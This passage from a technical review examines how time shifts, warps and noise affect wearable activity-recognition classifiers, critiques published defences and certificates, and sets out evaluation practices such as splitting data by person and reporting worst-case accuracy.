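Sampling gives the right value of $k$ on average (after rescaling), but not the right value of $1/k$. Suppose there are only two paths, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.5, whose reciprocal is 2. If the program samples one path at a time and takes the reciprocal each time, it gets 1.1 or 10, which average 5.6. So RO-TS keeps a running estimate $\omega_i$ for each series and divides by that:

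$$\omega_i \leftarrow (1 - \beta)\,\omega_i + \beta \sum_{P \in \text{sample}} e^{-C_P/\nu}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a current estimate of 0.5, the next value is 0.54 or 0.46, and the reciprocals are 1.9 and 2.2. One iteration of training then goes as follows:

1. Draw 10 to 25 training series and adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on their altered versions $X_i + a_i$.
2. Sample alignment paths for each of these series and update $\omega_i$.
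3. Move each $a_i$ one gradient step towards a higher loss minus penalty, using $\omega_i$ in the denominator.

The program stores each $a_i$ between iterations, so the attack continues where it left off. Training ran for at most 500 iterations. With 500 training series, that is at most 25 attack steps per series on average, which is a fairly weak attack.

Belkhouja and colleagues prove that the worst-case training loss comes within $\epsilon$ of its minimum after a number of iterations that grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$. The proof assumes, among other things, that the loss is close to its minimum whenever its gradient is small, which is a strong assumption for a deep network. The result concerns only the training loss and guarantees nothing about the label the classifier gives a new window.

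### Fifteen percent of the alignments

Belkhouja and colleagues report using "15 percent of the total alignments" to estimate the GAK distance, which can't be meant literally. The shortest series in their main experiments, apart from those in two multichannel datasets, have length 61. Two series of that length have about $6 \times 10^{44}$ alignment paths, and a computer that checked a trillion paths per second would need around $10^{32}$ seconds to check 15% of them.

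The appendix does not resolve this. It describes drawing random paths whose two indices always differ by less than half the series length, which nearly all paths do anyway. It does not give the number of paths. Perhaps the 15% refers to a pool of paths drawn in advance.

The number of sampled paths matters because the exact sum is not hard to compute. A grid like the one used to compute DTW can add up all the paths in $61^2 = 3{,}721$ cells. A single sampled path visits between 61 and 121 cells, so between 31 and 61 sampled paths take as much computation as the exact sum. Sampling saves computation only if the sample is small or the series is much longer.

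### What RO-TS was tested on

The experiments measured accuracy under FGSM, PGD and Gaussian noise on nine representative datasets. RO-TS beat networks trained on FGSM or PGD examples in most cases. Replacing GAK with Euclidean distance made RO-TS clearly worse on ECG5000, ERing and RacketSports, but made little difference on SyntheticControl and ArticularyWR.

None of these tests shifted, stretched or warped a series, so whether RO-TS helps against temporal distortion is an open question. The tests are evidence that it helps against noise, which is a bit surprising for a method motivated by the idea that noise is the wrong threat model for time series.

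### Changing the network

Pooling layers cause much of the sensitivity to shifts, so they are an obvious place to start. Suppose taking the maximum of each neighbouring pair gives $(0, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0)$. Keeping every other value, starting with the first, leaves $(0, 4, 0)$. If the signal arrives one step later, the same step leaves $(0, 4, 4)$, and the total rises from 4 to 8.

Fonseca and colleagues tested two remedies. Anti-aliased pooling blurs the series before discarding values. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the network keeps $(1, 4, 1)$ before the shift and $(0, 3, 3)$ after it, both of which total 6. The largest value still changes, so the shift would affect the output of a later layer that takes a maximum. Adaptive sampling compares the two possible sets of positions and keeps the one with the larger total, which gives $(4, 4, 0)$ before the shift and $(0, 4, 4)$ after it.

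With both remedies, the network kept its top class for 83.2% of sounds after a 50-millisecond shift, up from 74.0%. This gain was smaller than the gain for a 10-millisecond shift. Blurring along the frequency axis improved classification accuracy over the same network without blurring, but blurring only along the time axis did not. This result is not encouraging for raw accelerometer data, which has no frequency axis.

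Global average pooling removes the last layer's dependence on position and tolerates a longer pause between two movements better than a dense layer would. It does not help if the movements themselves speed up, because this changes the shapes in the filters' input.

A network can also be trained to undo the distortion before classifying the input. The Sequence Transformer of Oh and colleagues estimates a shift, a stretch and an amplitude correction for each input. In predicting deaths from 48 hours of intensive care records, it raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.838 to 0.851. *Temporal Transformer Networks* extends the idea to local warps and uses it to classify activities from skeleton data.

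Neither design guarantees that the correction is right. If an attacker applies $X'(t) = X(0.8t)$, the network's estimated stretch factor must become exactly 1.25 times larger to recover the same aligned signal. The part that estimates the factor is also a neural network, so an attacker can try to fool it too.

### Nearest neighbours under DTW

A nearest-neighbour DTW classifier ignores much of the timing by design, so it seems like a natural choice. Belkhouja and colleagues argue against it because it was less accurate than their convolutional network. It scored 56% on Epilepsy, compared with 95% for the network, and the gap on the other four datasets was 2 to 11 points. The 56% figure deserves little weight, though, because it is far below the archive's own result for the same kind of classifier.

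More seriously, a pure warp can still change the label. Take two training series, $A = (0, 0, 2)$ and $B = (-1, 1, 1)$, from different classes. With squared mismatches, the series $(0, 0, 1)$ is at a DTW distance of 1 from $A$ and 2 from $B$, so it gets $A$'s label. The series $(0, 1, 1)$ repeats the 1 instead of the 0, so its DTW distance from $(0, 0, 1)$ is zero. Yet it is at a distance of 2 from $A$ and 1 from $B$, so it gets $B$'s label. This can happen because DTW violates the triangle inequality.

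Memory and computation are further obstacles on a wearable. The device has to store the training windows, and comparing one new window of 128 readings with 5,000 stored ones requires filling 82 million grid cells.

| Design | Shift | Uniform stretch | Local warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased pooling or adaptive sampling | Small shifts, approximately | Not designed for it | Not designed for it |
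| Global average pooling | Yes, apart from padding, striding and new readings at the edges | No | Changed pauses, but not changed speed within a movement |
| Sequence Transformer | If it estimates the shift correctly | If it estimates the stretch correctly | No |
| Temporal Transformer Networks | Only as part of a warp | Only as part of a warp | If it estimates the warp correctly |
| Nearest neighbour under DTW | Mostly, except at the ends | Mostly, except at the ends | Mostly, but without a guarantee |

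### Recent defences against noise

Newer work has concentrated on reducing the computation that defences need. Han trains six copies of a network, five each with a different augmentation and one with none, and averages their outputs. The augmentations are adding uniform noise to about three quarters of the readings, zeroing single readings, zeroing short segments, adding Gaussian noise, and smoothing. With the InceptionTime network, training all six copies took 29.37% as long as PGD-based adversarial training.

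The ensemble's accuracy was 0.839 on unaltered series and 0.559 under PGD, compared with 0.807 and 0.538 for adversarial training. Under BIM, adversarial training was more accurate, at 0.577 compared with the ensemble's 0.543. The ensemble saves computation only during training, because a wearable would have to run six networks for every window.

None of the ensemble's augmentations or the six test attacks moves a reading to another time step, so the results do not directly measure robustness to shifts or warps. *ReLATE+* (2025) instead combines attack detection and classification with the selection of a resilient model.

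### A certificate for DTW

The certificates for transport cost and channel means do not cover general timing changes. Liu and colleagues offer the first certificate stated in DTW distance, but it is for anomaly detectors, and they leave classification to future work.

Their detector adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to 1,000 copies of a window and takes the median anomaly score. A change to the window with an $\ell_2$ norm of $r$ can raise that median no higher than the $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ percentile of the original scores, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 0.5$, that is the 84th percentile. If the 84th-percentile score is below the alarm threshold, no change of that size can set off a false alarm.

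To convert $r$ into a DTW radius $e$, Liu and colleagues use a well-known lower bound on DTW that ignores any altered reading lying within the range of the original readings up to $w$ steps away. Let $\Delta(t)$ be the largest difference between reading $t$ and any reading in that range, let $R$ be the $\ell_2$ norm of all the $\Delta(t)$, and let $M$ be the largest of them. Then

$$e = \sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R^2} - M \quad \text{if } r > R, \qquad e = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}.$$

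The certificate is useful only if the $\ell_2$ radius $r$ exceeds $R$, the signal's variation over $w$ steps. For the 2 Hz sine with the paper's settings (50 readings, $w = 4$), $R$ is about 5.7. With 1,000 noisy copies and $\sigma = 0.5$, $r$ cannot exceed about 1.23, so the certified DTW radius is zero.

More noise would not really solve this. A flat line is only 5.0 away from the sine in $\ell_2$, so any detector with $r > 5.7$ must classify a moving sensor and a motionless one the same way. Raising a norm bound creates the same dilemma, which arises here because the DTW guarantee is built on an $\ell_2$ one.

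On the benchmark data, the share of windows with a nonzero radius ranged from 10.56% to 99.86%, and average radii ranged from 0.011 to 0.351. A high share does not always indicate a good detector, because one that gives nearly the same answer for every window is easy to certify. The detector with the 99.86% share was tested on credit-card data, where its F1-score fell from 0.192 to 0.003 with the defence.

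Under the DTW-based attack with a budget of 1.0, the defence did better than both the undefended detector and one with an ordinary $\ell_p$ certificate.

| Dataset | F1 undefended | F1 with $\ell_p$ certificate | F1 with DTW certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| SMD | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| NIPS-TS-WATER | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

Converting $r$ into $e$ changes only the reported radius, not the detector's decisions, so the alignment with DTW cannot explain the improvement, as Liu and colleagues claim it does. The better scores must come from other differences between the two defences, such as the median or the step that removes noise before scoring.

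### Certifying the shift itself

A guarantee could instead cover the parameters of a distortion. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) classifies copies of an input that have each been transformed by a random amount, such as rotated by a random angle. The method is simplest when two transformations in a row add up to a single one of the same kind. In the paper's audio example, changing the volume by 2 decibels and then by 3 is the same as changing it by 5.

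Whole-step shifts add up in the same way if the tester re-cuts the window from a longer recording, but fractional shifts do not, because they require interpolation. Shifting $(0.2,\ 0.9,\ 0.4,\ -0.1)$ by half a step twice gives 0.60 and 0.40, while shifting it once by a whole step gives 0.9 and 0.4. A certificate would have to allow for this interpolation error.

*Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (2026) certifies the probability that a model misclassifies a recording after a random transformation, which is weaker than a guarantee against every transformation. If a classifier fails at one of 37 equally likely shifts, its error probability is only 2.7%, but an attacker who can choose the shift will succeed every time.

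No published certificate for sensor classifiers appears to cover local warps. A tester doesn't need one for whole-step shifts, because running a deterministic classifier on all 37 re-cut windows within 18 readings of the original shows whether any of those shifts changes the label.

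## How to evaluate wearable activity recognition

Studies of attacks on activity recognition have focused on noise. In *Adar*, Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2019) altered both motion signals and the features computed from them. Simple attacks cut a deep neural network's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.4% and a convolutional network's from 93.1% to 16.8%. Adversarial training raised the deep neural network's accuracy on adversarial examples by 49.1% in the worst case, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered data by 13.2%.

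In *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, the same researchers tested whether data altered to fool one system also fools another. They used three accelerometer datasets: the UCI smartphone dataset; MHEALTH, with sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle; and Daily Log, which seven people recorded during their normal routines. To compare model types, they altered 45 statistical features per window. For the other comparisons, they altered raw windows of 128 readings and used convolutional networks of identical design. The table gives the highest success rates in percent.

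| Made on → tested on | Any wrong label | A chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network → five other types of model (UCI) | 90 | 69 |
| Chest → left ankle | 40 | About 0 |
| Right wrist → chest | Over 90 | 80 |
| Left ankle → right wrist | 98 | 0 |
| UCI → MHEALTH | 40 | 0 |
| Daily Log → UCI | 82 | 12 |

Attacks transferred well between groups of people when any wrong label counted as a success, but not when the attacker had to produce a specific label.

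The highest attack success rates generally required very large changes to the data. Readings ranged from −1 to 1, and the loosest limit allowed noise to change each one by up to 0.9, or 45% of the full range. In the transfer from UCI to MHEALTH, the best attack succeeded 40% of the time at that limit but no more than 0.2% of the time at a limit of 0.1. With noise of 0.9, many windows may no longer show the original activity.

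The success rates also don't match their definition, which counts every altered window that the target misclassifies. The Carlini and Wagner examples had a success rate of only 7% on a nearest-neighbour classifier that misclassified 21% of the unaltered UCI test windows. The researchers probably left out windows that the target already misclassified.

None of the five attacks in this work changed timing. The researchers also chose datasets all sampled at 50 Hz and used one window length, so even accidental differences in sampling rate played little part.

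*Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) tested five networks that recognise activities or people from changes in Wi-Fi signals. It compared attacks that added ordinary noise with attacks whose noise had to vary smoothly over time and follow the physical correlations between frequencies and antennas. These constraints reduced the average success of white-box attacks on activity recognition from 53.5% to 27.1% on one dataset and from 75.4% to 19.3% on the other. The results varied widely, with standard deviations of 23 to 45 percentage points.

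On one of the tasks that identified people, the constraint raised the attack's success rate from 2.2% to 5.4%. As in the Wasserstein experiments, the less restricted search must have missed some adversarial examples. Smoothing the noise over time doesn't move any events, so this evaluation doesn't test timing either.

The evidence on timing comes from other work, such as the radar shift test by Czerkawski and colleagues and Maruyama's random circular shifts. *Smartphone Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition Robust to Different Sampling Rates* (2021) also addresses timing differences, but ones that arise in ordinary use rather than from an attack.

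### Who can change the timing

An evaluation should begin by stating what the attacker can alter, because this determines which distortions are possible.

| Access | Possible changes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Raw stream on the device | Delays, dropped or repeated readings, noise | The attacker cannot use readings that do not exist yet |
| Stored file | Any warp in either direction, and noise | Other copies of the recording may reveal the change |
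| Sensor clock | A shift or change of rate for every channel on the device | The attacker cannot warp one axis separately or alter a value directly |
| The wearer's movement | Pace and pauses | The wearer cannot control individual readings, and the true label may change |

The limit on the raw stream is easy to overlook. If the attacker can hold back at most $b$ readings, then

$$t - b \le \tau(t) \le t.$$

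Slowing a 50 Hz signal by 5% adds 2.5 readings of delay every second, so after a minute the output is 3 seconds behind. The signal can then be sped up only until the output catches up with the present. An attack that freely warps a window in both directions therefore needs a stored file or a system that tolerates some delay.

One could reasonably object that few people would attack a step counter, and that anyone who wants a higher count can shake the device. Physical attacks on wearables also lack experimental support. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026), a survey of 127 papers, calls them "entirely unvalidated" for worn motion sensors.

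Temporal distortions also happen by accident, through slow clocks, dropped readings and changes of pace. Some uses have higher stakes than counting steps. *Sensor Validation and Diagnostic Potential of Smartwatches in Movement Disorders* (Varghese, van Alen and colleagues, 2021) used smartwatch recordings and questionnaires to distinguish Parkinson's disease from similar disorders, with a balanced accuracy of 74.1%. An insurer that gave discounts for exercise would create a motive for fraud, although shaking the device might be easier than warping its data.

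Testers should report accuracy both under random distortions, sampled as often as they occur in real use, and under the most harmful distortion a search can find.

### Splitting the data by person

When windows overlap by half, each one shares 64 of its 128 readings with the next. Suppose a tester randomly puts 80% of the windows in the training set and 20% in the test set. A test window shares no readings with the training set only if both its neighbours are also in the test set, which has a probability of $0.2^2 = 0.04$. About 96% of the test windows therefore contain readings that are also in the training set.

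This leak is especially harmful when the test measures robustness to time shifts. Moving a test window by 64 readings turns it into its neighbour, which has an 80% chance of being in the training set. The classifier may then appear robust to the shift because it memorised that neighbour during training.

Splitting the data by person removes the overlap between training and test sets, and also tests the classifier on unfamiliar ways of moving. In *Embedded Inter-Subject Variability in Adversarial Learning for Inertial Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Calatrava-Nicolás, Miyauchi and colleagues (2025) tested on one person at a time and trained on the others. They used two of the people in the training group to monitor overfitting and took the scaling limits from the training data alone. "Adversarial learning" in their title means training a network to ignore differences between people,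 not defending it against attacks.

A robustness test should also keep the test people's data out of every choice that affects the result. The tester should set the distortion limits and choose the defence using data from the training people. For a transfer attack, the tester should train the surrogate on data from people outside the test set, unless the threat model gives the attacker the test people's data.

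Calatrava-Nicolás and colleagues discarded windows that contained more than one activity. That gives clean labels, but a device in use also records transitions, such as when someone stands up. The tester should keep these windows, score them separately, and set a rule for how much of a window an activity must fill to determine its label.

### Ranges from people and devices

Evaluators can base distortion limits on measurements of real devices and wearers instead of setting them arbitrarily. *Smart Devices are Different* (2015) examined 36 phones and watches of 13 models and found that differences in sensors and software significantly reduced recognition accuracy. The table lists suggested starting points for a 50 Hz classifier with windows of 128 readings that overlap by half.

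| Variation | Evidence | Starting point for a test |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the window | The start is arbitrary | All 64 whole-step positions |
| Small error in the clock rate | Up to 0.6 Hz below 100 Hz | $a$ from 1 to 1.006 |
| Larger error in the sampling rate | A few to several Hz | For an error of 3 Hz, $a$ from 0.94 to 1.06 |
| Offset between two devices | An average drift of 2.51 seconds per day | About 5 readings after one hour without synchronisation |
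| Walking pace | Cadence measured in many people | Limits that depend on each window's own cadence |

Varghese and colleagues found the 0.6 Hz error by checking the timestamps of two Apple Watch models. With that error, the timing is off by only 0.8 readings at the end of a 128-reading window. Other devices can be much less accurate. *A 'one-size-fits-most' walking recognition method for smartphones, smartwatches, and wearable accelerometers* (2022) uses 20 public datasets with nominal rates from 20 to 205 Hz, and the actual rate in some of them was several Hz off.

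Errors also vary from moment to moment. *Preliminary study on activity monitoring using an android smart-watch* reports that the sampling rate fluctuates, especially when other programs keep the processor busy. According to *Using smartphone accelerometer data to obtain scientific mechanical-biological descriptors of resistance exercise*, a busy Android phone can delay or drop readings. In *A dataset for complex activity recognition with micro and macro activities* (2020), a low watch battery slowed sampling and left gaps in the data.

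Replaying real sequences of intervals between readings imitates these faults better than adding independent random jitter, because a busy processor probably affects several readings in a row. The dataset *Heterogeneity Activity Recognition* (2015) contains recordings from nine people and 12 devices, with separate times for when each reading was created and when it arrived. The tester can measure the intervals between creation times and apply them to other recordings.

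The effect of dropped readings depends on how the software handles timestamps. If it ignores them, losing five readings at 50 Hz moves everything afterward 0.1 seconds earlier. If it uses them to interpolate linearly, later events stay at the right time, but a straight line replaces the missing movement. The tester should use the same method as the product.

The clocks in separate devices drift apart slowly. *Temporal Alignment of Dual Monitor Accelerometry Recordings* (Brønd, Pedersen et al., 2021) compared hip and thigh monitors worn by 2,513 people and found that the clocks drifted apart by more than 15 seconds in a week for 37.4% of them. A drift of 15 seconds per week changes the timing within a 2.56-second window by only 0.06 milliseconds, so stretching one device's signal to imitate it is pointless. The accumulated offset matters instead, because it reaches about 2 seconds after one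 day.

*NiMBaLWear analytics pipeline for wearable sensors* reports an average drift of 2.51 seconds per day across 126 people. The standard deviation was 3.81 seconds, so some pairs of devices will need a much wider range. How often the product synchronises its clocks should determine the limit of that range. In *A Case-Study on Variations Observed in Accelerometers Across Devices*, Alvarado, Quadri and colleagues (2022) had to align their recordings by eye because an automatic method failed.

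*Normative Database of Spatiotemporal Gait Metrics Across Age Groups* gives an average walking pace of 111.87 steps per minute for people aged 31 to 40, with a standard deviation of 8.87. Two standard deviations below the average is 94 steps per minute. With the earlier upper limit of 128 steps per minute for walking, a walk at the average pace could have a stretch factor from 0.84 to 1.14.

These limits would not suit older wearers. In *Daily-Life Walking Characteristics of Older Adults*, the median habitual cadence was 92.1 steps per minute for women and 86.4 for men, so a lower limit of 94 would exclude the usual pace of more than half of the participants. Median fast cadence was 17% higher than habitual cadence for women and 20% higher for men, so large changes of pace are normal even for one wearer. The rules for label preservation still apply, particularly if the task is to grade gait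 or intensity.

### Distorting the signal before preprocessing

The tester should distort the raw signal and then run the product's own filtering, window cutting and normalisation. Otherwise, the classifier may receive inputs that the real system could never produce.

Normalising the window $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 gives $(-1, -1, 1, 1)$. If the next reading is 1 and the tester re-cuts the raw signal one step later before normalising, the result is about $(-1.73,\ 0.58,\ 0.58,\ 0.58)$. Shifting the normalised series instead gives $(-1, 1, 1, 1)$, which has a mean of 0.5 rather than 0. The product cannot produce that input, so an error on it is weak evidence about the product.

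Filters cause a similar problem. If a filter removes everything above 20 Hz, speeding up the filtered signal by 10% moves its highest frequencies to 22 Hz, but the product's input never contains anything above 20 Hz.

*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter in an example from particle physics. It examines a network that helps operators at CERN align crystals in a particle accelerator. The network's input comes from two radiation monitors. The software normalises each window separately and adds zeros at the start to reach a fixed length.

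Fink and colleagues put these steps inside the model under attack, so that gradients passed through them to the raw signal. They also gave the noise a realistic structure, in which one part affected both monitors together, as a change in the beam would, and a smaller part affected each monitor separately.

The classifier's accuracy on 296 unaltered test windows was 0.939. With the full method, PGD reduced accuracy to 0.794. When the researchers instead attacked the normalised input directly and ignored the preprocessing, the attack software reported a robust accuracy of 0.095. This rose to 0.767 when they passed the same examples through the real pipeline and checked them against the noise limits, so most of the apparent failures were not valid attacks on the deployed system.

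Fink and colleagues tested noise rather than timing, but the same structure would suit temporal distortion. For the sensors on device $d$, the tester can use

$$\tau_d(t) = \tau(t) + o_d,$$

where $\tau$ is a warp common to the whole body and $o_d$ is a small clock offset. If only one device has a faulty clock, the tester should distort that device alone.

### Gravity and rotation

A wrong clock rate and a change in the wearer's pace need different treatment, even at the same stretch factor. A pure time warp correctly models a wrong clock rate, but a change of pace also multiplies body acceleration by $a^2$ and rotation speed by $a$, while gravity stays the same.

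Suppose gravity contributes $1g$ along one axis and a step adds $0.4g$. At $a = 1.1$, the new peak should be $1 + 0.4 \times 1.21 = 1.48g$. Multiplying the whole reading by 1.21 would instead give $1.69g$, and a motionless sensor would read $1.21g$. The tester therefore has to estimate gravity, scale only the remainder, and add gravity back, which still gives only an approximation.

A tester who stretches a recording to imitate a slower movement must also reduce the gyroscope readings, or they will disagree with the accelerometer. If a device turns through 90 degrees in one second, the gyroscope reads 90 degrees per second and gravity moves from one accelerometer axis to another. Stretching the recording with $a = 0.8$ makes the turn last 1.25 seconds, so the gyroscope readings add up to $90 \times 1.25 = 112.5$ degrees, while the accelerometer still shows a turn of 90 degrees. Reducing the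 gyroscope readings to 72 degrees per second makes the two sensors agree.

When an attack alters the clock, the disagreement of 22.5 degrees is real, and a defender could use it to detect the attack. A clock error of 0.6% would change the total by only about half a degree, which sensor noise could easily hide. The check also needs a turn that changes the direction of gravity relative to the device. If the device spins around a vertical axis, the accelerometer doesn't register the change of angle.

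Altered readings must also stay within the sensor's range. In the comparison by Alvarado and colleagues, one phone could measure only up to about $2g$. If a faster movement would exceed that range, the tester should clip the signal as the sensor would, rather than discard the example.

### Separate and combined attacks

Robustness to noise says little about robustness to timing, so the tester should measure each separately and then combine them:

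$$X'(t) = X(\tau(t)) + \delta(t).$$

The limit on $\delta$ should apply to the difference from the warped signal, because even a small time shift could use up the whole budget if the difference were measured from the original signal.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 100 unaltered windows. An attacker can make it mislabel 20 of them by adding noise alone and 15 by changing the timing alone. An attacker who can choose either method for each window can cause between 20 and 35 errors, depending on how many windows are vulnerable to both. Using both methods on the same window may cause more errors. For example, if the correct class leads by 0.5, and noise and a time shift each reduce that lead by 0.3, neither changes the label alone, but together they may.

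Testing every combination of 64 positions and 21 stretch factors takes 1,344 runs per window, which is manageable for a small network. Local warps need a gradient search with several random starts. The tester should rerun every search from scratch on the defended model.

### Average and worst-case accuracy

Measuring accuracy separately at each time shift can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a tester tries 11 shifts on each of 100 windows, and the classifier labels 95 windows correctly at each shift, though not necessarily the same 95. It makes 5 errors per shift and 55 in total, but these could affect as few as 5 windows or as many as 55.

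| Pattern of errors | Accuracy at every shift | Windows correct at all 11 shifts |
|---|---|---|
| The same 5 windows fail every time | 95% | 95 |
| The 55 errors fall on 20 windows | 95% | 80 |
| Each error falls on a different window | 95% | 45 |

In the middle row, an attacker who can pick a shift for each window defeats 20 windows, even though the average accuracy is still 95%. For a set of shifts $S$ and $N$ windows, the two measures are

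$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{N|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{s \in S} c_{i,s}, \qquad \text{robust} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{s \in S} c_{i,s},$$

where $c_{i,s}$ is 1 if the classifier labels window $i$ correctly at shift $s$ and 0 otherwise. The tester must keep the result for every window and shift, because nobody can work out robust accuracy from the averages.

An attacker who can only offset a clock once, without seeing the movement, has to use the same shift for every window. The right measure for that attacker is the lowest accuracy at any single shift, which is still 95% here.

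The set $S$ should include the unaltered window, and the tester should compare each prediction with the true label. Fink and colleagues instead compared each prediction with the classifier's original prediction, so a window that the classifier always gets wrong could count as robust.

### Continuous recordings

A wearable classifies a continuous stream, so the attacker cannot choose a separate distortion for each window. When windows overlap by half, each reading normally appears in two of them and must have the same value in both. The tester should apply one distortion $\tau$ to the whole recording and then cut the result into windows.

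This rules out some attacks that work on isolated windows. Suppose one window is most vulnerable to a shift of +5 readings and the next to a shift of −5. The attacker has to slow the signal by $10/64$, or about 16%, to move between them over 64 readings. A stretch limit of 5% would allow a change of only 3.2 readings over that span.

A constant shift of the whole stream is simpler to test. It only changes where the windows begin, and a shift of 64 readings produces the same windows again. Running the classifier from each of the 64 starting positions therefore covers every shift by a whole number of readings, apart from effects at the ends of the recording.

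Products may also smooth their output, for example by reporting the most common label among the last five windows. An attacker then generally has to change at least three windows to guarantee a wrong result, and three consecutive windows cover 5.12 seconds. If each window had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, at least three of five would be wrong only 5.8% of the time. But a steady change of pace or clock rate affects neighbouring windows in similar ways. If all five windows always failed together, the error rate would stay at 20%.

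The attacker should target the final smoothed label, and the tester should report how long wrong labels last. Smoothing could remove a correct fall alarm even without an attack, because at most two overlapping windows contain the whole of a one-second fall and the other windows in a five-window vote could outnumber them. For rare events, the tester should count missed events and false alarms per day, as well as the share of correct windows.

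Fink and colleagues made an attack persist by optimising one noise pattern to affect 16 successive windows. The noise changed the predicted class throughout the target region. This is only a proof of concept, because they tested a single recording. Their windows also advanced by one reading at a time, so all 16 contained nearly the same data. Wearable windows that advance by 64 readings would be a harder test of persistence.

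### Results per class and per person

Overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix of activities. Sitting, standing and lying down make up about 55% of the windows in the UCI dataset, and changes of timing barely alter a motionless signal. If a classifier gets all of these windows right but only 60% of the walking and stair windows, its overall robust accuracy is still 82%. The tester should report accuracy for each class separately and show which labels replace the correct one, because mistaking a fall for lying down may do more harm than mistaking walking for climbing stairs in a fitness app.

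Results also vary between people. On PAMAP2, a dataset with eight usable participants, Calatrava-Nicolás and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.870 with a spread of 0.122. If that spread is the standard deviation between people, a 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 0.77 to 0.97. Treating 1,000 windows from the same eight people as independent would narrow the interval to 0.85 to 0.89, which is misleading because windows from one person resemble each other.

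The tester can estimate the uncertainty simply by resampling whole people, with all their windows, and recomputing the result many times. This estimate is unreliable with only a handful of people, so the tester should also list each person's clean and robust accuracy. To compare two defences, the tester should first calculate the difference for each person, because the defence with the better average may still fail badly for the slowest walkers.
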